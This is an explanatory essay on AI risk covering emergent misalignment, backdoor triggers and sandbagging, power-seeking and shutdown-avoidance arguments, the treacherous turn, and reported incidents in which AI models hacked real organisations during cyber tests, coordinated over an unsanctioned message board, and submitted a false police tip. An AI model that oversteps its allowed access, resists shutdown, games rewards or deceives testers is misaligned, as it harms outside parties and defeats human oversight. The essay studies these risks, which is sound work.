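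Betley and colleagues suspect that the implied intent matters more than the code. An assistant that gives a student a flawed program on request is being helpful, while one that hides the same flaw in a customer's program is betraying the customer. The researchers got a similar effect without any code by fine-tuning on lists of numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911, though it was strongest when they phrased their questions like the training examples.

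Two further results show how testing can miss such problems. Betley and colleagues trained a model to be misaligned only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would see nothing wrong. The effect was also nearly absent in weaker models but reached about 50% in GPT-4.1, a newer model than GPT-4o, so a developer who had tried the experiment on a weak model first would have had little warning.

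### Did anyone predict it?

Before publishing, Owain Evans, the project's supervisor, and his team showed researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the survey was pre-registered, meaning the team recorded its plan beforehand, and that the experts failed to predict the result. Evans described it to 80,000 Hours as a "little survey" and said he knew of no theory that had predicted this kind of generalization.

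The survey was small, so it is limited evidence about what experts in general believed. But respondents only had to recognize the outcome as likely when they saw it on a list. The unforeseeable-risks argument concerns a harder task, because developers have to think of the possible outcomes themselves. Many people said afterwards that the result was obvious, which is a good reason to ask for predictions beforehand.

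Soligo and colleagues offer an explanation for this broad misalignment. A model can reduce its errors on a set of harmful examples by learning to give bad answers in that one subject, or by learning to give bad answers in general. They found that the general solution fits the examples better, holds up better when the model is slightly disturbed, and takes a smaller change to the model to achieve the same result. To get the narrow solution, they had to add a penalty for drifting away from the original model's behavior. If this is right, we should expect ordinary training on such examples to produce broad misalignment, because giving harmful answers in general is simpler to learn than giving them only about medicine.

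Other researchers have predicted where the effect will appear. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the internal activity of six models before fine-tuning to measure how closely each of 822 questions resembled the planned training data. After fine-tuning, the models gave more malicious answers to questions that were closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Almost no such relationship existed before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

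So people could have extracted the information, but it is less clear that they would have. Li and colleagues already knew that the effects of harmful training could spread when they asked where they would spread, and nobody had a reason to make their measurement until the accident had happened.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, hadn't predicted the result either, but he called it "possibly" the best AI news of 2025 up to that point. He reasoned that if teaching a model one bad habit makes it bad in general, its good habits must be linked too, and this might keep AI systems useful for longer before they become dangerous.

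### How large is the effect?

The 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected because they produced interesting behavior. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had pre-registered. Rates were also low in some smaller models. Betley and colleagues saw misaligned answers only a few percent of the time in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba that they used to study how the effect develops.

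Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with more than a million answers. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested showed it consistently, and both had over 200 billion parameters. They also found that the models learned to write insecure code well before they became misaligned. They could usually avoid the misalignment altogether by stopping the training early, and still keep more than 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Experiments with one smaller model had led Betley and colleagues to doubt that this would work.

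Early stopping is a useful remedy that takes little effort, but a developer has to know when to stop. Schreiber and Goldstein knew because they tested for misalignment every five steps. A company fine-tuning a model in 2024 would have had no reason to run that test.

An early replication, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, asked its fine-tuned model what it would do as ruler of the world. The model proposed compulsory kindness and a global network of "empathy centers". The replicators concluded that fine-tuning had weakened the model's inhibitions without giving it bad aims. One benevolent answer is compatible with the original result, in which four out of five answers were not misaligned, but it is evidence against the view that fine-tuning made the model thoroughly evil.

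The effect is also sensitive to things that shouldn't matter. Li and colleagues roughly halved it by rewriting the same training material in a different format. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) misaligned a model and found that about 40 good examples seemed to cure it and even protect it from relapse. But the good examples were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), measured rates also shift substantially with a different judge or cutoff, even when the answers are the same.

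By contrast, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes four models that started with different mixtures of training text, including one with extra examples of well-behaved AI. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets. The effect is therefore real, but the 20% figure is a poor guide to its size in other models. Because the effect depends on the format and length of the examples, it is harder to anticipate than one that always appears.

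### Why tests before release miss things

Developers test a model before they release it, and a good enough test would catch even a problem nobody had predicted. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how models perform in these tests and how they behave in use.

Some of the gap comes from poor tests. A model may get a multiple-choice question right by using a shortcut instead of the skill the question is meant to measure. But good scores can mislead even when the test is sound. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers fine-tuned models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as the originals on standard tests. Nobody can test every use in advance. Other researchers got past a model's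 safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

The newest difficulty is that models can increasingly distinguish a test from real use, and may behave differently when they do. In some experiments they have deliberately underperformed. A test may then mostly measure how a model behaves when it detects a test. The extreme version is Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates until it is powerful enough to stop. But a model can make test results unreliable without any long-term plan, if it has learned to respond differently to inputs that look like tests.

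Developers have already had to make decisions without knowing fully what their models can do. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, although the companies had not confirmed this danger.

Skeptics can also use the evaluation gap. If laboratory tests are poor predictors of behavior in use, then alarming laboratory results are weak evidence of harm outside the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues accept that some behaviors observed in experiments may not carry over to real use, and Betley and colleagues say the same of their own test questions. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats emergent misalignment as proof of danger, but it makes reassuring results less reliable too, so it does not help a developer who wants to know that a model is safe.

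### Unforeseeable, unforeseen or harmless

A surprise is merely unforeseen if someone could have predicted it with the methods of the time, and unforeseeable if nobody could have. Most of the laboratory surprises look merely unforeseen. Anyone who had scored answers digit by digit could have watched addition improve. Finding emergent misalignment took only a fine-tuning run and a few questions, and the team that found it wasn't looking for it. The tipping point at a loss of 2.2 is more likely to have been unforeseeable, because models with a higher loss performed no better than chance, so their scores showed no sign of it. Even there, someone might have found an internal precursor like the one Howe used.

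Probably no experiment could prove that a surprise was unforeseeable. Once people find the causes of an effect, it seems in retrospect that they could have predicted it, and if they find none, they may not have looked hard enough. The laboratory evidence supports the claim that developers' lists of what their AI systems might do have been incomplete, and that they left out kinds of behavior experts thought unlikely, but it can't support the claim that nobody could ever write a complete list.

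For a developer about to release a model, the modest claim that some dangers go unforeseen may be enough, because an unforeseen danger does the same damage whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. The distinction between unforeseen and unforeseeable matters more for deciding how to respond. If surprises are merely unforeseen, more research and testing should make them rarer, and strict conditions on development could loosen as the science improves. If some are unforeseeable, developers will always need safeguards that don't depend on a list of known dangers.

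Most of these surprises were harmless, and many were welcome. Developers wanted models that could add or pass exams, even if those abilities appeared abruptly. Emergent misalignment produced disturbing answers, but it appeared in models that researchers were studying, and nobody acted on the harmful advice. The published record is also biased, because researchers write papers about surprising results and seldom about models that behaved as expected. It contains no case in which an unforeseen ability or behavior did irreversible damage, but laboratory experiments were very unlikely to produce one because researchers were watching the model and could switch it off.

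## Why might an unforeseen behaviour be a catastrophe and not a fault to be fixed?

Some surprises from AI are merely odd. *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (Krakovna, 2015) describes a program meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead designed a makeshift radio that picked up a signal from nearby computers. Nobody was harmed, and the researchers could try again.

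Defenders of the unforeseeable-risks argument have to show that a highly capable system's unforeseen behaviour could do very large-scale harm that people might be unable to repair.

### Instrumental goals

The case for large-scale harm usually starts from instrumental goals, which help with almost any other aim. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have such goals by default, and Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012. Swoboda and colleagues list the usual examples: staying in operation, acquiring resources, becoming more intelligent and keeping one's present goals. A system whose only goal is curing malaria, for instance, has a reason to prevent engineers from changing that goal to writing poetry, because it would probably cure less malaria after the change.

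An AI system doesn't have to be hostile to cause a catastrophe. Krakovna points out that people routinely destroy animal habitats to get natural resources, and that an AI system with any goal could always use more computers. The system doesn't have to be conscious or fear death either, though some of the literature suggests otherwise. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. One paper, for example, described AI developing motivations as it became aware of its "own mortality". But a robot that plans its deliveries well will plan to recharge, whether or not it feels anything, because it can't make deliveries with a flat battery.

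A capable system could use the resources people need to live, and if it avoids being switched off, people lose the simplest way of correcting it.

### The power-seeking theorems

Skeptics have long suspected that this reasoning treats machines too much like people. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to answer them mathematically, without assuming anything about human psychology.

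In a simplified case, an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to one room, where it will stay forever. The right door leads to three rooms, and it can choose which one to stay in. Each room has a random reward, a number for how much the agent values being there, and the agent always goes to the room with the highest reward. Each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the best, so the best room is behind the right door three times in four. The agent usually goes right because most of the rooms are there, not because it values choice for its own sake. If the left room represents being switched off, three out of four such agents will avoid it.

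The result does not depend on the rewards being random. Any four different rewards can be arranged among the rooms in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the highest reward behind the right door. Turner and colleagues proved a more general version. Roughly, if one choice offers a copy of everything the other offers, and perhaps more, then at least as many arrangements favor the first choice as the second.

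They define an agent's power in a given position as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a position the agent can't leave scores 1/2. A position where the agent can either stay or move to one other position scores 2/3, because the agent can take the better of the two. In this sense, keeping options open is a way of seeking power.

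One of their examples is the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game ends on a single final screen, but a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of different situations. So for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's real score, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward should stay alive.

Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also acknowledged two differences between their agents and real ones. The theorems are about optimal policies, which always make the best possible choice, and trained systems rarely do. Designers also usually try to choose good rewards rather than picking them at random. Turner and colleagues still expected the main conclusions to hold, and warned that it might be hard to specify rewards that do not encourage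 harmful power-seeking.

### What the theorems leave out

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks these gaps are fatal. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he argues that people need to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make, and that a theorem which ignores those choices can show at most that designers should use some judgment. He also objects that the theorems describe agents clever enough to overthrow humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't.

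Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

1. Power would help many agents achieve their goals.
2. Many agents will pursue power.
3. Many agents will pursue so much power that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently lose control of its future.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Of the many people who want a raise, very few want to rule the world. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, which the theorems do not come close to proving.

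Thorstad also objects to judging how likely a behaviour is by counting the shuffles of an agent's values that would produce it. He would help an old lady across the street, but he could instead rob, blackmail or murder her, and most ways of shuffling his values among these four outcomes would make him a criminal. Adding more crimes to the list doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because his values didn't come from a shuffle. Nor do an AI system's values, which come from training, a process the theorems do not describe.

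Another of his examples can be adapted to the two doors. Suppose designers replace the single room on the left with ten connected rooms where the agent can only count sheep. Ten of the 13 rooms are now on the left, so by the same reasoning about 77% of agents with random rewards should go left and stay there harmlessly. If they would, designers have an easy way to make AI safe. But if a clever agent wouldn't favor the left because it would see that the ten rooms are much the same, then the number of rooms is a poor guide to its behavior.

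This seems a decisive objection to using the theorems as a forecast. More modestly, they do show that willingness to be switched off is a fairly special preference, which designers can't expect to get by accident. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the theorems to trained agents in 2023. Elstner, commenting on an online forum, sees this as some support for the view that particular systems will seek power, but Thorstad replies that the extension covers only keeping options open and avoiding shutdown.

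The dispute is about what training produces. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumors to run more trials. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused on moral grounds. He expects AI systems to be misaligned to some degree, perhaps by caring slightly too much about green tea, but he knows of none that is close to being misaligned enough to cause a catastrophe.

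Krakovna had anticipated this reply. She argued that a system can understand human values perfectly without adopting them, just as people understand what evolution shaped them to do and still eat too much sugar. GPT-4o is also a poor example for Thorstad's case, because it sometimes recommended enslaving humanity after Betley's team fine-tuned it on insecure code. It never tried to do so, and the experiment is not evidence of a drive for power. But if a model's stated values can change so easily, they give little assurance about how a more capable successor would act.

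### Two senses of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the standard case for existential risk contains a logical mistake. They reduce it to two premises: the "singularity claim", that AI may reach superintelligent levels, at which point people lose control of it, and the "orthogonality thesis", that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think the first is about general intelligence, the kind people have, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill in finding the means to a given end. A purely instrumental reasoner might work out how to cover the planet in paperclip factories without ever asking whether it should, a question a generally intelligent one could ask. If the premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow, and if they use it in the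 same sense, at least one of them is false.

The obvious reply is that questioning a goal need not mean giving it up. A father may learn that evolution explains why he loves his children, think hard about this, and love them as much as before. He decides whether to go on caring about them by consulting what he already cares about. An AI system could likewise examine its goals and keep them. It might also be dangerous without examining them, because planning, persuasion and hacking are all skills in finding means to an end. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that an instrumental AI could do "very significant damage" if people design or use it badly.

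A forum post, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, argues that the orthogonality thesis shows only that a superintelligent system *could* have hostile goals, but writers on AI risk have slipped into suggesting that it probably would. This criticism doesn't refute the unforeseeable-risks argument, which claims only that some outcomes could be severe. But the less likely those outcomes are, the harder it is to justify expensive precautions against them.

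### Failures nobody can learn from

Engineers make most things safe by learning from failure. When a bridge collapses, investigators find out why, and later bridges are stronger. Even when engineers can't recover a space probe, they learn something for the next one. An existential catastrophe would leave nobody able to use the lesson. Swoboda and colleagues write that if superintelligent AI does pose such a risk, "humanity likely gets only one chance to get the response right".

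Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Roman Yampolskiy disagree about whether this applies to AI. They set out their views in separate episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break the arguments of hundreds of the podcast's guests into premises and find where they conflict. Two human reviewers checked a sample of 200 arguments, and both accepted 196 without reservation.

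LeCun compares AI to the turbojet. Engineers began without a general theory of turbojet safety and refined their designs over decades, making the engines both better and safer. He expects AI to improve gradually, reaching a cat's intelligence before a person's, so developers can add guardrails as they go. He sees no reason for anyone to give machines a desire to dominate, which he thinks evolution built into social species. If some systems go wrong, he argues, people can use good ones against them, and he notes that countermeasures have followed every earlier technological breakthrough.

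Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He says such control would be like writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug, and keeping it that way for a century or more while it rewrote itself and dealt with malicious people. An existential catastrophe, he says, would leave no second chance, unlike a cyberattack, from which a company can recover.

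Koçak and colleagues found seven points of conflict between the two men and traced them to three underlying questions:

- Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- Could good AI systems contain a rogue one, so that people could recover?
- Does the historical pattern of countermeasures hold for failures that nobody can recover from?

Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, so their disagreement is not about values. The podcast's other guests also rarely disagreed over values. Among pairs who disagreed about existential risk, about two-thirds of the underlying conflicts were over forecasts or cause and effect, and only 11% were over values. In principle, evidence could therefore settle much of the dispute.

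Yampolskiy sets the standard higher than it needs to be by asking for a guarantee of safety, since people accept many things without one. If the chance of an irreversible failure stays at 0.1% a year, it adds up to about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years, which supports his point that a small risk becomes a large one if it never goes away. But if safety research halves that annual risk every decade, the risk is about 1% in the first decade, 0.5% in the second, and so on, and the total never exceeds 2%.

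The risk will fall like this only if people survive the failures and keep learning from them. LeCun's turbojets failed on test stands, where engineers could examine the wreckage. His argument works for AI if weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones would, only less badly. In Bostrom's treacherous turn, the weak system doesn't fail, so after years of testing developers would wrongly conclude that stronger versions were safe too.

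### The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument

Critics also reply that a catastrophe could not come out of nowhere, because people would have many opportunities to prevent it. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" (By 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, though mainly from misuse.) Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as follows:

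1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after development had passed several distinct checkpoints.
2. At these checkpoints, people decide whether to build it, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and whether to shut it down if it becomes threatening.
3. At any checkpoint, people have the opportunity to intervene.
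4. People can therefore prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

The checkpoint about resources is more persuasive than it may look. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and data centers, so some critics infer that a superintelligence would protect humanity, just as people have reason to protect the plants that make their oxygen. It could hardly do without people until machines ran the entire economy, which is a long way off.

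Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any safeguard applied after the system exists would work. They argue that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, impersonate people and hack into weapons systems without anyone granting it access. It could also hide copies of itself on many networks, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause chaos. These arguments follow almost directly from the definition of superintelligence, but they are much weaker for a system at roughly human level, which might fail at any of these things and be caught.

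Swoboda and colleagues think the decision whether to build the system at all is a more promising checkpoint. But it works only if people recognize that they are about to build something dangerous, agree about it and then act. Abilities can appear unexpectedly, and experts disagree about how to interpret the warning signs. Competition also gives companies a reason to play down the danger. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but no leading laboratory joined.

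The number of checkpoints matters less than whether they would all fail for the same reason. Suppose there are five, and each would stop a dangerous system 80% of the time. If they fail independently, all five will fail only about once in 3,000 cases (0.2^5). But if there is a 10% chance that nobody recognizes the danger until it is too late, all five will fail at least 10% of the time, and adding more checkpoints of the same kind won't bring that below 10%. Unforeseen dangers are especially likely to make all the checkpoints fail together, because nobody at any of them knows what to look for.

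### Disaster without a decisive moment

All of this assumes a single system that does something dramatic. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes that kind of "decisive" risk from "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms build up until society can no longer recover. Swoboda and colleagues report that critics of the takeover scenario similarly suggest AI could cause a slow-moving disaster by making existing problems worse, even without superintelligence.

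Suppose a country's hospitals, banks and power companies each hand their planning over to AI and let go of the staff who used to do it. In the first year, any of them could reverse the decision fairly easily. They can reconsider every day after that, but no single day brings a good reason to stop. Twenty years later, nobody remembers how to do the work by hand, and a fault that spreads from one system to another could bring down all of them.

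A slow disaster gives people more time to notice the damage and learn from it, so the argument that there would be no second chance is weaker. It is also harder to show that the damage would be permanent, since societies have recovered from wars and plagues.

Accumulative risk is a different problem for the unforeseeable-risks argument, because it may be that nobody was careless. Swoboda and colleagues imagine researchers who work separately and responsibly, but whose results are dangerous in combination. One could call their failure to coordinate careless, but if every technological accident counts as carelessness by definition, it is trivial to say that careless development causes accidents.

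### Danger from an aligned system

Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that general intelligence endangers whoever has it, an argument that does not depend on misalignment. In about 300,000 years, modern humans have built weapons that could wipe them out, while horseshoe crabs have lasted 450 million years without creating any comparable threat to themselves. When an asteroid killed off most of the dinosaurs, the animals that survived tended to be small, to eat almost anything or to live in burrows, and there is no sign that intelligence helped. Among mammals today, species with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction, partly because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

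Klotz explains the pattern by saying that intelligence lets a species change its surroundings in ways it can't fully predict, and that every major ability that intelligence brings can also do harm. Even a well-aligned AI would have this problem, and might run into it much faster than people did.

The biological evidence is weak. Klotz compares one species with whole groups of related species, such as horseshoe crabs, but no single horseshoe crab species is 450 million years old. Humans are the only example of a generally intelligent species, and they are not extinct. Klotz concedes that the long-lived lineages are the survivors among many that died out. Klotz also concedes that the best objection to the argument is that only an intelligent species could deflect an asteroid.

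Chlorofluorocarbons also illustrate the point about prediction. Chemists introduced them around 1930 as a refrigerant much safer than the toxic gases then in use, and they worked as intended. More than 40 years later, in 1974, other chemists warned that the compounds could destroy the ozone layer, and governments took another 13 years to agree to limit production. A loyal and well-meaning AI that invented a hundred such compounds in a year would leave people far less time to discover the harm from each and agree on a response.

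## What does careless development add to the danger?

Two companies could train identical models and still expose the public to very different risks if one took less care. Suppose the first company tests its model on thousands of tasks, runs it on machines with no internet access, monitors records of what it does and can shut it down within seconds. The second skips most of these precautions to release its model three months earlier.

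These precautions differ in how well they protect against a danger that nobody has listed. A test mostly finds what its designer thought to look for. Containment depends much less on foresight, because a model with no network connection can't attack a hospital's computers, whether or not anyone expected it to try. Monitoring falls in between, since someone reading the records may notice something odd that nobody predicted. A way to stop the system helps only if someone realizes in time that they should use it, which the owner of Wiener's bottle factory did not.

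### Tests that reached real systems

Before releasing its models, Anthropic regularly tests how well they can hack. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model is given a fictional scenario and a target machine, and must retrieve secret information from that machine. The models run without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with cyberattacks.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which models doing these exercises broke into the systems of real outside organizations. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

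In the most serious incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers later restarted the model from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped.

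The other models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was using a replica. It stopped its attack once it realized the mistake, but in most of the researchers' reruns it carried on. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task.

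In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. By September, it regretted drawing such a firm conclusion from what the models wrote. It now also blames two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing a task.

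Anthropic's own failures are easier to identify. Nobody made sure the test was isolated, and the instructions did not state which systems the model could attack. Individual runs involved 10 to 34 hours of activity, and nobody intervened to stop the attacks. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January and came to light only in August, after an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Its tests before release had given no warning either, because Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

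The harm was real but limited. The models intruded on several organizations, copied data and deleted some of it. Anthropic found no sign that they had pursued any aim beyond the exercise, worked together or tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic was judging its own products, though it has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate. Even if Anthropic's judgment is too favorable, the harm was not close to a permanent catastrophe.

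Anthropic believes that none of these incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. If so, one ordinary precaution would have prevented them without anyone having to predict what the models would do. But isolation would also have left the models' recklessness undiscovered, so developers still need to find out how a system behaves, even if they contain it.

Such incidents can also happen without a misconfiguration. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during its own exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

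Other developers have had similar problems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a case in which OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board over several days to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August 2026 and *The Indian Express* in September.

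Carelessness can also affect what a model learns. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, and if a task has a flaw, a model may learn to exploit it, which is called reward hacking. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident. This version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. The attack was easier in the simulation than in reality, but the result suggests that carelessly designed training tasks could give a model a harmful tendency, and careless containment could then let the model act on it.

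### The false murder tip

On July 18, 2026, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was visiting randomly selected web pages, inventing tasks to do there and doing them. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to sign in to sites, open accounts, buy anything, give out personal details or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The model then took a harmful action that the list did not name. One could reply that inventing evidence in a murder case is plainly destructive, and that any sensible person would have read the instruction as forbidding it. In that case, the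 developer was relying on the model's judgment as well as the list, and that judgment was poor.

The tip did little harm because the site marked it as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The failure of monitoring was much worse. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, more than two months after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police knew nothing until Anthropic contacted them on October 7, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and they criticized the delay. Most of the delay came from Anthropic's failure to notice the tip, but it also failed to report the tip promptly, taking nine days after the discovery.

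Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip with several other kinds of misbehavior, such as getting around restrictions on data that required a fee. The company considers them much less severe than the hacking incidents and calls their real-world impact "minimal". The damage does seem minimal, but people had little to do with that, since a spam filter stopped the tip and nobody at Anthropic was watching.

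### Racing to be first

Competition is one reason developers might skimp on these precautions even though they know about them. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its speed is its skill minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its system causes no disaster, so a winner that chose 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing one.

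Suppose two teams are competing, and each team's skill is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Neither knows its own skill or its rival's, and each thinks losing would be as bad as a disaster. A team's prospects are therefore its chance of winning without a disaster, which is its chance of winning multiplied by its safety level. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each has prospects of 0.40 (50% of 0.8). But a team that cuts its safety to 0.7 raises its chance of winning to almost 60% and its prospects to about 0.42, which gives its rival a reason to cut too. Neither team gains by cutting further once both have reached 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. Each team's prospects are then 0.25, half of what they would have been if both had taken every precaution.

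More teams increase the danger, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. In this version of the model, a team stops benefiting from cutting safety once its safety level equals its chance of winning. With five teams, that level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

Knowing more about rivals can also make the race more dangerous. Suppose both teams know exactly how skilled each one is. The weaker team has nothing to lose, so it will give up safety altogether if this might let it win. To stay ahead, the stronger team must then keep its safety level no higher than its lead. If their skills are 0.7 and 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. A team with a large lead can be much more careful, but the average lead is only a third, so the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

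These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Two teams that knew nothing about their skills would take every precaution if each valued a rival's safe success half as much as its own, or if skill mattered twice as much. The model also assumes that one team wins decisively and that safety precautions always slow a team down. In an ordinary market, customers may prefer a reliable product, and a company that causes a scandal can lose business. The model is most worrying when teams expect the winner to take everything.

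In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a race between countries to build AGI could lead to a "race to the bottom" on safety. They note that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. But they do not think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence, so American leaders could help to start the race by treating it as inevitable.

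Secrecy between rivals might make developers less inclined to cut corners, but Rendall and colleagues argue that it could also make war more likely. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries could misjudge the balance of power and both expect to win.

### One mistaken release is enough

Even developers who aren't racing can be dangerous as a group. Suppose ten developers could each release the same harmful system, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It is most serious when nobody can reverse the release, for example because others have copied the model's published weights.

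Carelessness makes the problem much worse, but the problem exists even if none of the ten developers is careless and each is right 95% of the time. The chance of a harmful release is 89% if each developer has a 20% chance of error, and about 10% if each has a 1% chance.

Although independent judgment usually helps people catch each other's mistakes, here it makes a harmful release more likely, because any of the ten developers can act alone. If all ten relied on the same test, they would make the same mistake, and the chance of a harmful release would fall from 40% to 5%. A better remedy is to let a developer release the system only if at least one other also judges it safe, which would reduce the chance from 40% to about 9%.

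Requiring everyone to agree would create the opposite problem. If the system is safe but each developer has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them would block it. If the system could cure a disease, that would be a serious loss. So the curse is a reason to consult others before doing something irreversible, but it doesn't justify giving every worried person a veto.

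### Accidents without a villain

Competition and mistaken judgments don't explain why a company would accidentally leave a test connected to the internet. The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a more general explanation in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that have both interactive complexity, where the parts can affect one another in ways nobody expects, and tight coupling, where one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in.

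Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a control panel light suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. In Anthropic's tests, the statement that the model had no internet access similarly recorded what somebody had intended.

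Other researchers replied that some organizations run hazardous systems for years with remarkably few accidents. Their work became known as high-reliability theory, and one of their main examples was the aircraft carrier. Planes land within seconds of one another on a crowded deck, among fuel and weapons, with a crew that is mostly young and constantly changing. The crews train continually, check one another's work, treat small errors as warnings, and allow even a junior sailor to halt a landing.

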